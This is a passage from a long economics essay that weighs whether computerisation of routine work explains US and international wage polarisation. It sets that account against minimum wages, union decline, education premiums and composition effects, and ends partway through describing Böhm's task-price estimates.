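A 1994 redesign, halfway through the polarising period, made the survey's earnings questions more complicated, and the share of people who did not answer them rose from 15 per cent in 1993 to 31 per cent by 2001. Officials fill in missing earnings with estimates based on similar workers. Autor, Katz and Kearney say they could not fully correct for the redesign. The redesign matters less for the 90/50 ratio, which grew for 25 years, than for a change of 4 per cent in the 50/10 ratio.

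Their 2006 paper explains the change in pattern with a three-task model in which college graduates do abstract work. Everyone else chooses between manual work, at which they are equally good, and routine work, at which their ability differs. As computers get cheaper, routine pay falls, and some routine workers move into manual jobs and hold down pay there. Once computers do all the routine work, nobody is left to move, and cheaper computing raises both manual and abstract pay. Pay at the bottom could therefore fall behind at first and recover later.

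This explanation of the 1980s can account for average pay by type of job, but not for wage percentiles. In the model, manual pay always rises relative to the price of a unit of routine work. Average pay in routine jobs can still rise relative to manual pay through a composition effect as workers leave those jobs, but those workers remain in the overall wage distribution. If a routine worker is at the median, a manual worker is at the 10th percentile and the workforce stays the same, the model implies that the 50/10 ratio falls from the start. The actual ratio rose by 21 per cent between 1979 and 1987.

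### Why the starting year matters

Between 1987 and 2025, real pay rose by 53 per cent at the 10th percentile, 28 per cent at the median and 52 per cent at the 90th, a deep and nearly symmetrical U. Between 1979 and 2025, the increases were 29, 30 and 64 per cent, which do not form a U. The results differ because a comparison starting in 1987 includes the recovery of low pay but omits its sharp fall between 1979 and 1987. By 2024 the 50/10 ratio had returned to its 1979 level.

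The timing of the recovery also fits badly with the routine-work account. Nearly two-thirds of the fall in the 50/10 ratio since 1987 came after 2012, when low-wage occupations had already stopped gaining employment share. Jobs and wages both polarised for roughly one decade, and the gains and losses were small. This is too little evidence to support a general claim that automating routine work raises low pay relative to middle pay.

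The evidence that the middle fell behind the top is much stronger, since the 90/50 ratio rose over every period in the table. But skill-biased technical change also predicts this widening gap, so the gap cannot show that routine-biased change is the better explanation.

### The minimum wage

The main rival explanation for the lower half of the distribution is the minimum wage. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while consumer prices rose by more than a third. David Lee argued in 1999 that this explained much of the rise in inequality in the 1980s, and David Card and John DiNardo took the same view in 2002. DiNardo, Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux had earlier ranked labour-market institutions, such as the minimum wage, as the most important factor, though they did not attribute most of the increase to these institutions.

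The difference between men and women supports the minimum-wage explanation. Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013), in *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, report that the 50/10 ratio for women rose from 1.47 in 1979 to 1.91 in 1988, as pay at the 10th percentile fell by 17 per cent. For men it rose only from 2.04 in 1979 to 2.28 in 1986. Women were more likely to earn close to the minimum wage, so its fall in real terms affected them more.

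Autor, Katz and Kearney accept that the minimum wage helped widen the lower gap in the 1980s, but they make three arguments against giving it a larger role.

- Most of the growth in inequality was above the median, where a minimum wage has little effect. Among men, the 90/50 gap accounts for about 80 per cent of the growth in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles from 1980 to 2005.
- The minimum wage tracks the lower gap well only until 1987.
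- Low-wage jobs lost employment share in the 1980s. If a lower minimum had merely made those workers cheaper, employers should not have wanted relatively fewer of them.

The argument about pay above the median is correct, but it does not address pay below the median, the only place where wage polarisation differs from a general rise in inequality. The argument about employment depends on census occupation codes. Lefter and Sand found that the contrast between the 1980s and 1990s disappears when they match the codes differently. Mishel and colleagues removed the jump caused by new codes in 1983 and found almost as much job polarisation in the 1980s as in the 1990s.

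The evidence that increases in the federal minimum wage raised low pay after 1987 is mixed. Before 2000, the 10th-percentile wage made its largest annual gains in 1991, 1997 and 1998, each during or soon after a rise in the federal minimum, although falling unemployment also helped in the late 1990s. The increase from $5.15 to $7.25 between 2007 and 2009 came during a deep recession and had no such lasting effect. Real pay at the 10th percentile was lower in 2012 than in 2007. The federal minimum has not changed since 2009, but many states have raised their own.

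Accounting for the minimum wage can also change estimates of technology's effects. Katz cites a 2024 study by Jonathan Vogel in which including the minimum wage reduces the apparent slowdown in demand for graduates since the 1990s. Acemoglu and Loebbing's model also lost part of its U-shape when they added the actual minimum wages.

### Steady job trends and abrupt wage changes

Mishel and colleagues accept that technology changed the mix of occupations but deny that this change explains what happened to pay. Middle-wage occupations have been shrinking since at least 1950, but wage inequality began to rise only at the end of the 1970s. From then on, these occupations shrank at a fairly even pace, while the 50/10 ratio rose sharply, stopped rising in about 1987 and then fell. The steady decline of middle-wage occupations is a poor explanation for these two sudden changes in the direction of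 wage inequality.

They also tested the two steps that should connect jobs to wages. If demand for an occupation rises, its employment and pay should both grow, and changes in occupational pay should then alter the overall wage distribution. Decade by decade, they found little or no relationship at either step.

Low-wage service work is the most important case because Autor and Dorn attributed polarisation at the bottom to its growth in jobs and pay between 1980 and 2005. According to Mishel and colleagues, essentially all the pay growth came in the late 1990s, when the service share of employment was flat, and most of the employment growth came in the 2000s, when service pay was falling. These jobs also made up less than 13 per cent of employment in 2007, which limits how much they could have affected the overall wage distribution.

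Women's pay in the early 1990s also fits the theory poorly. The service share of women's employment fell faster than in the 1980s, which should have hurt women at the bottom of the wage distribution, but women's 50/10 wage ratio fell by about half a per cent a year. Men's employment in high-wage occupations almost stopped growing in the 2000s, yet their 90/50 ratio still rose.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Mishel and colleagues ask why the gap between middle and low wages did not narrow in the 2000s, when service employment appeared to grow three times as fast as in the 1990s. But they also found that a change in occupation codes in 2003 had greatly exaggerated the growth of low-wage work. A smaller increase in demand would have had less effect on pay.

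Task economists reply more broadly that pay and employment moved together. In the 1980s both grew most at the top, and in the 1990s both grew more at the two ends than in the middle. If the supply of workers had been the main cause, relative pay should have fallen in the groups that grew. Comparing pay with employment is the right kind of test, but this comparison covers only two decades and depends on the disputed occupation codes for one of them.

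A defender of the task account could also argue that technology had a steady effect on low pay while institutional changes, such as the frozen minimum wage, caused sudden shifts. This is plausible, but the task account would then no longer explain why the lower gap changed direction, which was one of the main reasons for proposing it. As Mishel and colleagues point out, Acemoglu and Autor acknowledged that their model was to some degree "purpose-built" to interpret the wage patterns. An explanation designed to fit the 1990s needs support from other periods, and the 2000s did not provide it. Some economists now attribute the timing to technology that makes skill matter less within routine jobs.

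Acemoglu and Restrepo found that groups of workers more exposed to automation had worse wage growth between 1980 and 2016. Katz cites this as evidence for task displacement. It does not rely on changes in how many people each occupation employs, and it is better evidence that automation affected pay than any chart of occupations. However, it does not support wage polarisation, because these are the estimates that Acemoglu and Loebbing used, and in them automation did not lower the 50/10 ratio.

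### The case for bargaining power

The balance of power between workers and employers might explain wage trends in the lower half of the distribution if technology does not. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), by Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, attributes weak wage growth to policy choices that favoured employers, including the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. Bivens and Zipperer see technology as mostly a distraction from these causes.

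One fact in its favour is that wages at the bottom and the middle fell behind productivity by similar amounts. The institute calculates that if pay had grown as fast as productivity since 1979, the 10th-percentile wage in 2025 would have been 45 per cent higher and the median 43 per cent higher. A technology that replaced mainly middle-skill workers should have hurt the median more. Pay for the top 1 per cent rose by 182 per cent between 1979 and 2023, roughly three times as much as at the 90th percentile, and gains that concentrated are hard to link to routine tasks.

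The bargaining account can also explain why wages at the bottom have moved in both directions, since workers lose leverage when unemployment is high and regain it when employers are short of staff. But a gap between wages and productivity does not identify its cause. Automation can hold wages below productivity by replacing workers, and it can also weaken their bargaining position by giving employers an alternative. Unions also protected many middle-wage workers, so their decline could have held down middle wages even without computerisation. Wage percentiles alone cannot distinguish this effect from that of the loss of routine work.

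### Education premiums since 2000

Katz estimates that rising returns to education account for 75 per cent of the increase in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent of the increase between 2000 and 2023. The other large component is growing inequality among graduates, including the rise of the top 1 per cent.

The wage gains of workers with only a four-year degree and those with postgraduate degrees had already diverged in the 1990s. Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) found that the wages of workers with only a four-year degree rose rapidly relative to those of high-school graduates from 1979 to 1987 and then stopped gaining, while workers with postgraduate degrees continued to pull ahead of those without a degree.

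Economists disagree about when the college premium stopped rising. Katz says it stopped in about 2015. *Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* reports that growth had been slowing since the 1980s and that the wage gaps were essentially unchanged between 2010 and 2015. It considers two possible causes: the shift away from middle-skill occupations and weakening demand for advanced cognitive skills. In an interview with the Minneapolis Fed, the economist Leila Bengali describes the premium as flat since 2000.

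The earlier date is stronger evidence against skill bias, because computers continued to spread for decades after 2000. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (2025) made a similar argument in a critique of Katz's talk, saying that the evidence of the past 25 years fits the theory poorly. Bengali argues that newer technology has not favoured graduates as strongly as before, so firms can make more use of workers with a high-school education. She does not attribute the flat premium to AI, since it began long before AI tools were common. The gap between the actual premium and the one Katz's model predicts has grown since the pandemic. He lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible causes, without choosing between them.

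The education premium is flat but still large. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings*, median weekly pay for full-time workers aged 25 and over in the third quarter of 2026 was $819 without a high-school diploma, $993 with one, $1,140 with some college or a two-year degree, $1,602 with a four-year degree and $1,932 with a postgraduate degree. The smallest increase, from high school to some college, was about 15 per cent, so median pay did not dip at the middle levels of education.

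### Compression after 2020

When the American economy reopened after the pandemic, employers struggled to fill low-paid jobs, and wages at the bottom of the distribution rose quickly. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023), in *The Unexpected Compression*, attribute the rise to competition between employers. Young workers without a college education became more likely to leave low-paid jobs, and those who changed employer received most of the gains. Employers had previously been able to pay less because their workers rarely left.

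The 2023 version of the paper estimates that this reversed about a third of the four-decade rise in inequality between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The April 2024 version estimates about a quarter. In the Economic Policy Institute's series, a little over a fifth of the increase between 1979 and 2019 had been reversed by 2025, with the reversal entirely in the lower half of the distribution.

US wages compressed rather than polarised between 2019 and 2024. In an Economic Policy Institute breakdown, real pay rose by 15.3 per cent at the 10th percentile, 5.8 per cent at the median and 6.9 per cent at the 90th, with the slowest growth, 4.6 per cent, at the 70th. Low-wage occupations also lost employment share for much of the period. When pay rises while employment share falls, the usual cause is a shortage of workers. By the task economists' test, therefore, higher demand for low-wage work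 did not cause these gains.

Wages may also be an incomplete measure of compensation for these years. The introduction to Autor's talk at Markus' Academy, *Unexpected Compression*, raises the possibility that white-collar workers received part of their compensation as flexible hours and work from home. If so, wages overstate how much the compensation gap between white-collar and blue-collar workers narrowed.

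Dube, in *The Wage Compression that Persisted*, tracked wage percentiles to November 2025 and found that most of the compression had lasted. But the lowest-paid workers had stopped making relative gains. The Economic Policy Institute reports that real pay in 2025 fell by 0.3 per cent at the 10th percentile and rose by 0.8 per cent at the median. Growth was fastest at the 40th percentile, at 1.9 per cent, so the pattern was closer to a hump than a U, though one year's figures for single percentiles are noisy.

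Job changes, which had driven the gains, were also raising wages less. Fortune (2025) reports that wage increases for people who changed jobs fell from 20 per cent in 2022 to 7 per cent in July 2025. From May to July, people who changed jobs did no better than those who stayed.

The bureau's 2026 figures cover the weekly pay of full-time workers, so they are not directly comparable with the hourly series. The table combines them with figures from its *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2025) and the 2008 edition of *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings*.

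| Third quarter | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 50/10 ratio | 90/50 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $345 | $720 | $1,708 | 2.09 | 2.37 |
| 2025 | $616 | $1,214 | $2,903 | 1.97 | 2.39 |
| 2026 | $634 | $1,232 | $2,919 | 1.94 | 2.37 |

The lower gap had not reopened by the autumn of 2026, and may have narrowed slightly. Consumer prices rose by 3.5 per cent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), so real weekly pay fell by about 0.6 per cent at the 10th percentile, 2 per cent at the median and 3 per cent at the 90th. Differences this small could be due to chance or to people rounding their pay to the nearest $50 or $100.

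The 90/50 ratio for full-time workers was the same in 2026 as in 2008, but in the hourly series for all workers it rose from 2.37 in 2008 to 2.51 in 2025. Even for the better-established half of the U, faster wage growth at the top than in the middle, the evidence from recent years therefore depends on which workers are included and how their pay is measured.

### Different people at the same percentile

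A percentile is a position in a ranking, and different people hold it in different years. In an extreme example, the number of full-time workers fell from 117 million to 104 million between the first and second quarters of 2020, while median weekly pay rose 6 per cent, from $951 to $1,008. The median rose because low-paid workers lost their jobs and dropped out of the ranking, which left a better-paid person in the middle, even though few people had received a 6 per cent raise.

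Slower changes in the makeup of the workforce also affect measured wages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that median pay can rise among both younger and older workers while the overall median falls, if the younger, lower-paid group becomes a larger share of the total. Dube checked for this by adjusting the post-pandemic figures for age, education and sex, and the wage compression became stronger. Such adjustments cannot account for skills that the survey does not record.

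Percentiles also don't track individuals. A clerk at the median who loses that job and becomes a cleaner may take a pay cut of a third, but the median hardly moves because someone with nearly the same wage takes the clerk's place in the ranking. The 10th percentile can rise in the same year. The Atlanta Fed's Wage Growth Tracker follows the same people for twelve months, and Dube uses it to find unusually strong wage growth for the lowest-paid quarter until 2023 and weaker growth since. But the tracker measures growth from each person's starting pay, and young workers in low-paid jobs often move up even when the pay for those jobs stays the same.

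## Whether middle wages fell behind in other countries

Firms in Germany, Canada and Australia could buy the same computers as American firms, at similar prices. If computers alone had set the pattern of pay, middle wages should have fallen behind both high and low wages in all of these countries. Middle-wage occupations did lose employment share almost everywhere in the rich world, but wage polarisation was much less common.

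The table shows real wage growth for men in full-time work. "Low" and "high" are the 15th and 85th percentiles in Germany, the 10th and 90th in Canada, and the two ends of the distribution in Australia. "Middle" is the median.

| Men | Low | Middle | High | Basis for ranking jobs | Did jobs polarise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1975–1989 | +16% | +16% | +27% | Median wage in 1980 | Yes |
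| West Germany, 1993–2004 | −5% | +4% | +13% | Median wage in 1980 | Yes |
| Canada, 1980–2005 | −5% | About 0 | +15% | Average wage in 1991 | Yes, until about 2000 |
| Australia, 1990s | About 0 | In between | About +30% | Average pay in 1986, or official skill grade | Yes |
| Australia, 2000s | About +10% | In between | About +30% | Average pay in 1986, or official skill grade | Clearly only when ranked by pay |

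Low pay did not gain on middle pay in any of these rows.

### Germany, Canada and Australia

*Revisiting the German Wage Structure* (Dustmann, Ludsteck and Schönberg, 2009) uses social security records that cover about 80 per cent of German workers. Low-paid men kept pace with the median until 1989 and fell behind it afterwards. Women's wages, however, polarised before 1989. Between 1975 and 1989 their pay rose by about 25 per cent at the 15th percentile and 22 per cent at the median, and during the 1980s it grew about 6 per cent more at the 95th percentile than at the median. Because so many women were entering work, this change may partly reflect who had a job.

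In Germany, the share of employment grew strongly in the best-paid occupations, fell in the middle and held roughly steady at the bottom. Among occupations in the lower half of the pay ranking, employment tended to grow more where wages grew less. Dustmann and colleagues take this as evidence against a demand-based explanation for the widening gap between low and middle pay.

Green and Sand's *Has the Canadian Labour Market Polarized?* (2013) found that men's wage growth in Canada between 1980 and 2005 rose almost in a straight line from the bottom of the wage distribution to the top. The choice of years matters here too, because recessions in the early 1980s and early 1990s pushed down pay at the bottom, which then recovered in the second half of each decade. Wage growth across the distribution is U-shaped when measured only over the recovery, but not over the whole decade.

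Canadian wages polarised somewhat after 2000, but mainly in some regions. In Alberta, low wages rose fastest between 2001 and 2006, when an oil and gas boom left fast-food outlets and similar employers short of staff. In Ontario, the largest province, inequality rose across the whole distribution in the same years. Both provinces had access to the same computers, so Green and Sand attribute the Canadian polarisation to the boom. They also applied their method to American census data on full-time workers and found wage polarisation only in the 1990s, and only among men.

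In Australia, whether the middle shrank depends on how "middle" is defined. Coelli and Borland (2015), in *Job polarisation and earnings inequality in Australia*, ranked occupations by their pay in 1986 and, separately, by an official grading of the skill they require. Machine operators and labourers were in the middle by pay but near the bottom by skill. The loss of their jobs therefore appeared as a shrinking middle in the pay ranking and a shrinking bottom in the skill ranking. Women's jobs did not polarise on either ranking.

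Between 1982 and 1990, real pay rose modestly for Australians in the bottom quarter and hardly changed for anyone else. The Accord, a national wage-setting agreement in force during this period, held down pay in general while allowing increases for the low-paid. Over the next two decades, wages grew faster the higher they were in the distribution.

A later OECD paper, *Income wealth and earnings inequality in Australia*, reports that incomes grew more slowly in the middle than at either end, but this does not show that wages polarised. Wage inequality rose, mostly because top earners' pay grew quickly, and people at the bottom offset this by working more.

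### Europe and the 35-country comparison

*De-routinization of Jobs and the Distribution of Earnings* (Longmuir, Schröder and Targa, 2021) makes the widest comparison, using survey data on people aged 25 to 55 in 35 countries. It defines the middle as everyone between the 25th and 75th percentiles of annual earnings. The share of workers in routine occupations fell in 30 of the countries, but earnings grew more slowly in the middle than at both the bottom and the top in only five: Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Switzerland and the United States. Inequality rose throughout the distribution in 14 countries, fell in 11 and hardly changed in five.

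Of the 20 European countries in the study, 12 had rising inequality and three had a U-shape. Longmuir and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Massari and co-authors that found no wage polarisation in Europe and only weak polarising effects of technology. The 2014 study suggested that the spread of part-time and temporary jobs may have held down pay at the bottom.

Of the five countries with a U-shaped pattern, only Belgium saw a clear rise in the bottom quarter's share of all earnings, of about 1 percentage point between 1995 and 2000. The share barely changed in Canada, Switzerland and the United States, so low earners there gained only relative to a middle that was falling behind. In Ireland it fell by 0.8 percentage points. Changes in occupations seemed to account for earnings growth at the bottom there, but that effect disappeared when the study used hourly pay.

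Canada's place on the list appears to contradict Green and Sand, probably because the Canadian comparison runs from 1994 to 2010. That period starts after the recession of the early 1990s had lowered pay at the bottom, and it includes the resource boom.

The count of five is limited evidence because the comparison covers 25 years for the United States but only three for Austria, Denmark and Estonia, which is too short to show the effect of a technology that spreads over decades. The study also counts any fall in the routine share as job polarisation, whether or not low-wage jobs grew. Still, the study shows that routine work can shrink under almost any pattern of earnings growth.

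### Developing countries

Poorer countries provide a less clear test, because their factories and offices may still be hiring routine workers while richer countries are cutting routine jobs. Routine employment rose in Brazil, Egypt, India, Peru and Slovakia, and Longmuir and colleagues think recent industrialisation may explain the rise.

Elsewhere in Latin America, routine jobs declined but the middle did not fall behind. In Chile the routine share of jobs fell, yet between 2000 and 2015 the middle half's share of earnings rose by 3.2 percentage points and the bottom quarter's by 1.8, while the top quarter's fell by 5. Colombia and Uruguay also lost routine jobs while the middle and the bottom gained.

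If losing routine jobs hurts middle earners, growth in routine jobs should help them. India fits this prediction. Its middle half gained 1.9 points between 2004 and 2011, and Longmuir and colleagues estimate that changes in occupations alone would have produced a gain of 2 points. In Brazil the middle gained 2.8 points, but occupations explain only 0.1 of that. In Egypt and Slovakia the estimated effect of occupations on the middle was negative even though routine work had grown. The Egyptian figures are rough because the survey recorded household earnings, which the researchers divided equally among the earners.

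### Computer investment and the wage bill

None of these comparisons measures computers directly. Guy Michaels, Ashwini Natraj and John Van Reenen did so in *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?* (2014), a study of information and communication technology (ICT) in industries in the United States, Japan and nine European countries between 1980 and 2004. They divided workers into three groups by education. The middle group included people who had finished high school and those with some college or a vocational qualification, though the exact boundaries differed between countries.

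For each group, they estimated an equation of roughly this form:

change in the group's share of the wage bill = β × change in (ICT capital ÷ value added) + other factors

The wage bill is everything an industry pays its workers. The other factors include the industry's output, its other capital and a separate trend for each country. The coefficient β was positive for highly educated workers, negative for the middle group and small for the least educated. New technology accounted for up to a quarter of the growth in demand for highly educated workers. Industries more open to trade showed a similar shift, but that link did not hold once the researchers controlled for research and development spending.

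This is good evidence that computers reduced demand for middle-educated workers, but it isn't evidence that their wages fell, because a group's share of the wage bill depends on its size as well as its pay. Suppose an industry has 30 low-educated workers earning 10 an hour, 50 middle-educated workers earning 16 and 20 graduates earning 30. The middle group receives 47 per cent of the wage bill. The industry then replaces ten of the middle group with graduates and gives the remaining 40 a 10 per cent raise. The middle group's share drops to 37 per cent, even though its hourly wage has risen and the other groups' wages haven't changed.

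A growing supply of graduates can also raise their share of the wage bill, because Katz and Murphy's estimate implies that graduate wages fall by a smaller percentage than graduate numbers rise. Comparing industries within a country reduces this problem, since they all recruit from the same national workforce. But because industries compete for the same workers, the comparison cannot show what happens to national wages. For example, a clerk's pay in a bank that buys computers depends partly on what insurers and hospitals offer clerks.

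### Why wages followed different paths

Collective bargaining is the best-documented reason for the differences. In Germany, employers choose whether to recognise a union, and those that do usually join an employers' federation that negotiates for a whole industry. The resulting agreements set pay for specific groups of workers, so they served as a system of minimum wages before Germany introduced a national one in 2015. The share of full-time male workers under such agreements fell from 87 per cent in 1995 to 73 per cent in 2004.

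Dustmann and colleagues estimate that this decline in coverage explains 28 per cent of the growth in the gap between the median and the 15th percentile over those years, and 13 per cent of the growth in inequality above the median. If coverage had stayed at its 1995 level, pay in 2004 would have been 5.5 per cent higher at the 5th percentile and 0.2 per cent higher at the 85th. They assume that technology did not cause firms to leave the agreements, and that the agreements did not affect pay in firms outside them.

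The OECD working paper *Automation and occupational wage trends* uses data on 15 countries and the 50 American states from the 1980s onward. It finds that bargaining coverage mattered more for wage growth in highly routine occupations than in others, and that those occupations lost coverage faster when national coverage fell. In the United States, earnings in highly routine occupations grew more slowly than earnings in low-paid occupations up to 2015. The paper estimates that they might have grown as fast if union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level.

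If that estimate is right, union decline could explain why middle wages fell relative to low wages in the United States. But coverage also falls when automation closes unionised factories, so the estimate may include some of automation's indirect effect in the effect of bargaining. The paper adds that higher relative pay for routine workers may increasingly reduce their employment, which is consistent with employers automating expensive labour first.

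Weaker unions can affect different parts of the wage distribution in different countries. In Germany, where union agreements had held up the lowest wages, the decline of unions widened the gap between low and median wages, while in the United States it may have narrowed that gap.

Green and Sand cite work by Nicole Fortin and Thomas Lemieux that attributes most of the recent polarisation at the very bottom of the Canadian wage distribution to changes in provincial minimum wages, particularly in the Atlantic provinces. As in the United States, faster wage growth at the bottom than in the middle may therefore reflect the minimum wage.

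The supply of educated workers explains some German wage changes well and others poorly. Men without an apprenticeship or further education fell from 26 per cent of the male workforce in 1976 to 12.5 per cent in 1990, and then only to 9 per cent by 2004. The decline probably slowed because many low-skilled workers arrived from East Germany and Eastern Europe after communism collapsed. When it slowed, the pay advantage of men with an apprenticeship over those without one began to rise by about 0.7 percentage points a year. A supply-and-demand model like Katz and Murphy's accounts for 94 per cent of the movement in this premium. When skill is measured by education, the pay of Germany's middle-skill workers therefore rose relative to that of low-skill workers while the number of middle-skill jobs was falling.

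The same approach fails for graduates. Their share of the male workforce rose steadily from under 5 to nearly 15 per cent, while their pay advantage showed no clear trend. The model explains only 18 per cent of the changes in that advantage and implies, implausibly, that more graduates meant higher graduate pay. Graduate pay is also the least reliable part of the data, because the records cap the highest earnings.

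Routine workers' place in the pay order varied by country. In Germany, the share of men who did routine tasks peaked in occupations near the 80th percentile of pay. In Australia, routine work was most common around the 60th percentile. In *Technological Change and Labour Market Institutions and Their Effect on Employment, Wages*, Haslberger (2021) found that, across ten rich countries, routine-biased change went with job polarisation only where routine occupations were concentrated in the middle of the wage hierarchy. Where routine jobs pay badly, losing them reduces low-paid employment instead.

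The pay ranking of jobs can also change. Haslberger found that robots appear to have lowered the relative pay of routine factory jobs, particularly in countries with strong legal protection for temporary workers. As those jobs fall in the ranking, their later disappearance looks more like a general improvement in the mix of jobs than polarisation.

Routine tasks in Germany were most common near the 80th percentile, which is a problem for the theory. If computers replaced those tasks, wages there should have lagged, but in the 1980s German men's wage growth accelerated above the 65th percentile. The measure of routine work is loose, since it counts anyone who reported doing tasks such as equipping machines or book-keeping, but it doesn't support the idea that routine work explains slow growth at the median.

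### Hidden polarisation or an American exception

Dustmann and colleagues lean towards the view that technology pushed wages in the same direction everywhere, and that institutions and labour supply hid the effect below the median. Middle pay fell behind high pay in Germany and the United States in both the 1980s and the 1990s, which suggests a common cause. The gap between low and middle pay widened a decade later in Germany than in the United States. Unions also weakened a decade later there, as the decline in low-skilled labour slowed.

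The other interpretation is that technology was not the main cause of the American U-shape. Computers spread in every rich country and in every decade since 1980, but low-paid men's wages rose relative to the median in the United States during the 1990s and rarely elsewhere. In Canada, low-wage occupations grew while their relative pay fell, which Green and Sand think looks more like an increase in the supply of workers than in demand for them.

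Longmuir and colleagues' decomposition helps choose between the readings. For each country, they estimated how earnings would have changed if only the mix of occupations and the pay in each had changed, with age, sex, education and industry held constant. The table shows changes in each group's share of total earnings, in percentage points.

| | Bottom quarter | Middle half | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
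| Germany, 1995–2011: actual change | −2.2 | −1.1 | +3.3 |
| Germany: occupations alone | +0.1 | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| United States, 1991–2016: actual change | −0.1 | −3.2 | +3.2 |
| United States: occupations alone | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

In Germany, occupational change on its own would have hurt middle earners and left low earners roughly where they were, so something else must have pulled low earners down. This pattern fits hidden polarisation, as do the results for Finland and Spain, where occupational change helped low earners but other forces outweighed it. In the United States, occupational change explains almost none of the loss for middle earners and would have hurt low earners more than middle earners.

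These are accounting exercises, so they cannot show what caused either pattern, and broad occupational groups may miss changes in tasks within jobs. But the masking argument is most plausible for Germany, where wages did not polarise, and least plausible for the United States, whose wages economists designed the theory to explain.

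## The price of routine work and the workers who do it

Composition effects can hide a fall in an occupation's task price. In logs, the change in its average wage splits exactly into two parts:

change in average log wage = change in log task price + change in average log skill of the people in the occupation

The firmest prediction of the routine-work account is that the price of routine work should fall relative to the prices of both abstract work (professional, managerial and technical tasks) and manual work such as cleaning and care.

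Suppose four clerks process 10, 20, 20 and 40 records an hour and the market pays a dollar a record, so they earn $10, $20, $20 and $40 an hour. New software cuts the price to 90 cents. The slowest clerk, who would now earn $9, takes a cleaning job at $9.50. The other three earn $18, $18 and $36. Average pay in the occupation rises from $22.50 to $24, although every clerk who stays earns 10 per cent less.

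The result depends on who leaves. The table gives changes in logs.

| Who leaves | Task price | Average skill | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.105 | 0 | −0.105 |
| The slowest clerk | −0.105 | +0.231 | +0.126 |
| The fastest clerk | −0.105 | −0.231 | −0.336 |
| Both | −0.105 | 0 | −0.105 |

### Who leaves routine jobs, and how they fare

One way around the problem is to follow the same people over time. *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) does this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which repeatedly interviews the same American families. The working-paper version, *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2012), covers 1976 to 2007. Abler routine workers were more likely to move into non-routine cognitive jobs, and less able ones into non-routine manual jobs. Routine occupations therefore lost workers from both ends of the ability range, so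 theory alone could not establish whether their average wage overstated or understated the fall in the price of routine work.

Cortes found that the wage premium in routine occupations fell significantly, and that workers who stayed in them had slower wage growth than workers in any other type of job. In *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, Cortes (2019) adds that men who stayed fell behind even those who had moved to lower-skill manual work, although people who make that move often take a pay cut.

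The two facts are compatible. Suppose a clerk earns 100 and could earn 92 as a carer. If the price of clerical work falls by 10 and the price of care rises by 6, the clerk can earn 90 in the old job or 98 in the new one. The clerk switches and ends up 2 worse off, while a colleague who stays is 10 worse off.

The colleague may still have been right to stay. A clerk who could have earned only 70 as a carer before the price change would earn 76 after it, which is less than the 90 from staying. Cortes's model assumes that workers sort themselves into jobs according to what they are relatively good at, so the faster wage growth of leavers partly reflects who chose to leave.

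People who lose a routine job against their will do much worse. *Consequences of job loss for routine workers* (2022) compares displaced routine and non-routine workers in Sweden and finds that the routine workers lost an additional year's worth of their earlier earnings and spent 180 more days unemployed. Switching to a non-routine occupation did not reduce their losses, and those who switched seem to have done worse in the short to medium run. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (2025), also a Swedish study, suggests why some people stay in routine work. Generalists were more likely to leave, and their pay then grew about as fast as that of similar workers who had started in non-routine jobs. Workers whose skills were specialised in routine tasks mostly stayed, and their pay grew more slowly.

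Yet a firm can cut routine work without hurting the people who do it. Battisti, Dustmann and Schoenberg (2024) studied firms that introduced new technology and reorganised. The routine share of these firms' jobs fell, but the workers who held routine jobs at the time suffered, on average, neither employment losses nor slower wage growth. More of them moved up to abstract jobs, helped by additional training from the firm.

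French records support the same conclusion. Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polarization*, tracked about 1.9 million workers between 1984 and 2021. Before 1994, the flow of people into and out of employment raised the routine share of jobs by about 0.25 percentage points a year. After 1994, it lowered the share by about 0.1 points a year, mainly because far fewer people entered clerical, administrative and supervisory work. Meanwhile, routine workers kept moving up to abstract jobs at a steady net rate of just over half a point a year, and workers without a college degree made up three-quarters of that net movement. There was no net movement down from routine to manual work.

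Changes in who works in an occupation affect its average wage. When an occupation stops recruiting, its workforce becomes older and more experienced, which raises average pay, while promotions out of the occupation lower it by removing some of the best workers. The French worker flows imply both effects.

The tasks within an occupation can also change. Uhlendorff and co-authors combined German surveys of job tasks with 25 years of pay records. Among occupations that started out routine, those that stayed routine had substantial wage penalties, while those that became less routine had stable or rising wages. Changes in who worked in these occupations did not explain the difference. If so, a single estimate for "routine occupations" mixes jobs that kept their old tasks with jobs that became less routine.

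### Estimating the price itself

Even with panel data, it is hard to separate changes in the price of clerical work from changes in a clerk's own skill, which grows with experience, because both affect pay. Böhm (2020), in *The price of polarization*, avoids most of this problem by comparing two generations at the same age. The data come from two American surveys that recorded test scores and risky behaviour early in life. One cohort of men turned 27 between 1984 and 1992 and the other between 2007 and 2009.

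The method uses the Roy model of job choice, in which each worker has a separate level of skill in abstract, routine and manual work. The log wage a worker could earn in each task is their skill in it plus the task's log price, and they choose the task that pays best. A worker who stays in one task gets its full price change, while one who switches gets roughly half the change in the old task's price plus half the change in the new one's. The clerk who became a carer, for example, got half of −10 plus half of +6, or −2.

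Nobody can observe the same man at 27 in both periods, so Böhm uses talents to predict who does what. Men with high mathematics scores tend to do abstract work, men with high mechanical scores routine work, and men with high verbal but low mathematics scores manual work. For men with a given set of talents,

wage growth between cohorts ≈ sum over the three tasks of (average probability of doing the task × change in its log price)

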